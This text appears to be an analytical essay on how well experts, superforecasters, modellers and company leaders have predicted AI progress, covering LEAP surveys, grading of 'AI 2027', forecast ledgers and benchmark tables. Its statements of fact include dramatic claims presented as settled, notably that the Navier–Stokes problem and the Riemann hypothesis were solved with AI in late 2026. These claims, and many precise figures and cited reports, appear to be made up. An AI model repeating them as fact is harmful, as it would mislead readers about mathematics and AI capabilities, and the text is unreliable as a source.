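LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. (These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.) Their estimates varied widely, from about 30% to 81%. They gave a 20% chance of such a result by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the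 equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge's Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the panel could have been reasonable and unlucky. Bad luck is a weaker explanation for the forecasts of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024. Todd reports that more than 1,000 took part and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, 28 years too late. His own estimate, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, was no better. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy" in 2025.

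The panel also underestimated AI on benchmarks. Todd, a LEAP panelist, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected AI to reach 33% on a coding benchmark by 2030, and it got there soon after the survey closed. The institute acknowledges that its experts tend to underestimate progress.

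Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. They also expected people to use AI for about 4% of their work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their errors were largest on mathematics and coding, where AI can check its own work, and smaller on AI's wider effects, except for revenue, which grew faster than almost everyone predicted.

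### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* has been graded several times by its own team, which estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that value only in October, about six months after. By this rough estimate, valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

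In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged across categories. Averaging across the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, and the group didn't want compute to count for almost half of the result. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the curve on the scenario's website, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

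Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in August, but part of the rise may come from dropping some predictions for 2025. One of these was that AI would score 85% on a software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by the middle of that year, when the best real score was 74.5%. One of the scenario's writers told the blog Second Thoughts that the grade for uplift is low because the group now thinks AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than it had believed at the time. In an invented example, the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.22. Uplift grew by about the same factor in both cases, but the revised figure has barely passed the scenario's starting point, so uplift seems to have made a tenth of the expected progress.

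The scenario overestimated how much the public would worry about AI and how quickly China's government would merge its AI companies' projects. It underestimated revenue. According to Todd, the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Dividing the scenario's schedule by the pace gives a date. In the scenario, which starts in April 2025, AI automates coding around the beginning of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

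| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 70% | Autumn 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

If AGI comes shortly before superintelligence, every row puts AGI before 2029 or at the very start of the 2029 to 2034 window. But in February the group expected compute and hiring to grow more slowly, and adjusting for that moved the last row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

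This method assumes that the second half of the scenario will prove as accurate as the first. The predictions graded so far concern revenue, compute, benchmarks and coding agents, and many of them extended trends already visible in early 2025. *AI 2027* makes a bolder prediction about 2027, when it has AI taking over research and speeding it up enormously. The first real evidence about that prediction is METR's November estimate for Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario did better here than the group's own model, which had treated such a speed-up as very unlikely.

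The writers also graded their own predictions. They published their spreadsheet and listed their misses, which makes the grade easier to check, but they chose which predictions to count and how to average them.

### The record of company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs well-known public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four failures came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

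The ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful, and it counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a failure. By December 2025 agents were writing about 80% of Karpathy's code, so Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date. If a company leader says something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen.

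If we stretch Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years by the same factor, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, a range that covers the whole 2029–2034 window. The factor comes from predictions about the next few months, and it may not hold for an event as large as AGI. A year after its deadline, Musk's prediction is still false by any test that requires AI to do expert work in every field.

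Company leaders have reasons to sound confident. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Ezra Karger, who leads LEAP, instead wants forecasts precise enough to check, such as when self-driving cars will provide a fifth of American ride-hailing trips. But wanting to attract money doesn't make a leader's forecast wrong, and over the last 18 months the leaders' claims were closer to what happened than those of the panels, which had no commercial interest.

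Most forecasts of AGI itself are still unresolved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after that essay, left the prediction unresolved in mid-2026 because no AI had yet carried out research from start to finish. It also judged AI revenue to be well behind his rough projection of $100 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure in July.

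### Does accuracy about next year carry over to AGI?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their views of the long-run risks were all close to zero. The tournament's longer-range AGI question won't have its first answer until 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five of those experts answered.

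Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found something similar in a survey of 421 people who follow AI closely. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and within about 13 points on two others.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
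|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

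People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts than those who expected them later, but the difference could be due to chance.

The two camps disagree about what benchmark scores imply. Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for automating remote work were decades apart, could forecast the same scores for next year. Lifland thinks high scores mean AI will soon do the work, while Erdil thinks they are much weaker evidence of that, so benchmark results alone can't settle the disagreement. Revenue is a better test because companies pay for AI that helps them, and it was nearly twice what a group that already expected fast progress had forecast. The lack of any visible effect on employment or economic output supports Erdil's view, though neither camp expected an effect so soon.

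Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Modellers who start from a trend are therefore using a method with a good record for forecasts of a few years. That record isn't evidence for the other settings in their models, such as the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

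### Little time on one side, shared assumptions on the other

LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and each survey covered many subjects besides AGI. Todd, who writes about AGI for a living, calls his own answers "rushed". AI researchers know the technology, but most have never practised forecasting or learned from the results. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model, and the AI Futures Project has worked on its forecasts for years.

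Forecasters who study AGI more closely don't necessarily make independent forecasts. Most of the detailed models derive AI's ability from effective compute, so if ability stops following compute, they will be wrong together. The modellers also defer to one another on the numbers that matter most. And people who choose to build such models are more likely than others to think AGI is close and dangerous. Three quarters of the people in Epoch AI's survey, who came from the same circles, gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. A panel of economists, policy researchers and computer scientists makes more varied mistakes, which partly cancel out unless the whole panel is slow to notice a change.

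### What the revisions show

The panels' long-range forecasts have moved mainly toward earlier dates. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys moved closer between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, and in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters in effect gave it 40% by 2047, though by a different test. By FutureSearch's rule, a good forecaster's next revision can't be predicted, so the panels are probably updating too slowly.

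LEAP asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. In the last few months of that period, every forecaster in FutureSearch's collection who changed a date moved it earlier. The LEAP panel saw the same coding agents and its answers hardly changed, although LEAP's question was about AI's importance and not AGI's date.

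The modellers have revised their forecasts both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project gave its April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters who respond to evidence should do this, and it means that a gap of two or three years between two modellers' medians carries little information, since one of them may revise by that much within months. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the modellers were also slow, and that many of November's revisions only made up for updates people should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

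A reader who doesn't want to choose between the modellers and the LEAP experts can average their forecasts. The modellers' side could be represented by the hypothetical forecaster who allowed for a possible three-year pause, with a 64% chance of AGI by the end of 2034. The LEAP experts give about 13%. Weighting the two equally produces 38 or 39%. The modellers need nearly three quarters of the weight for the average to pass 50%, which would keep the median inside the 2029–2034 window.
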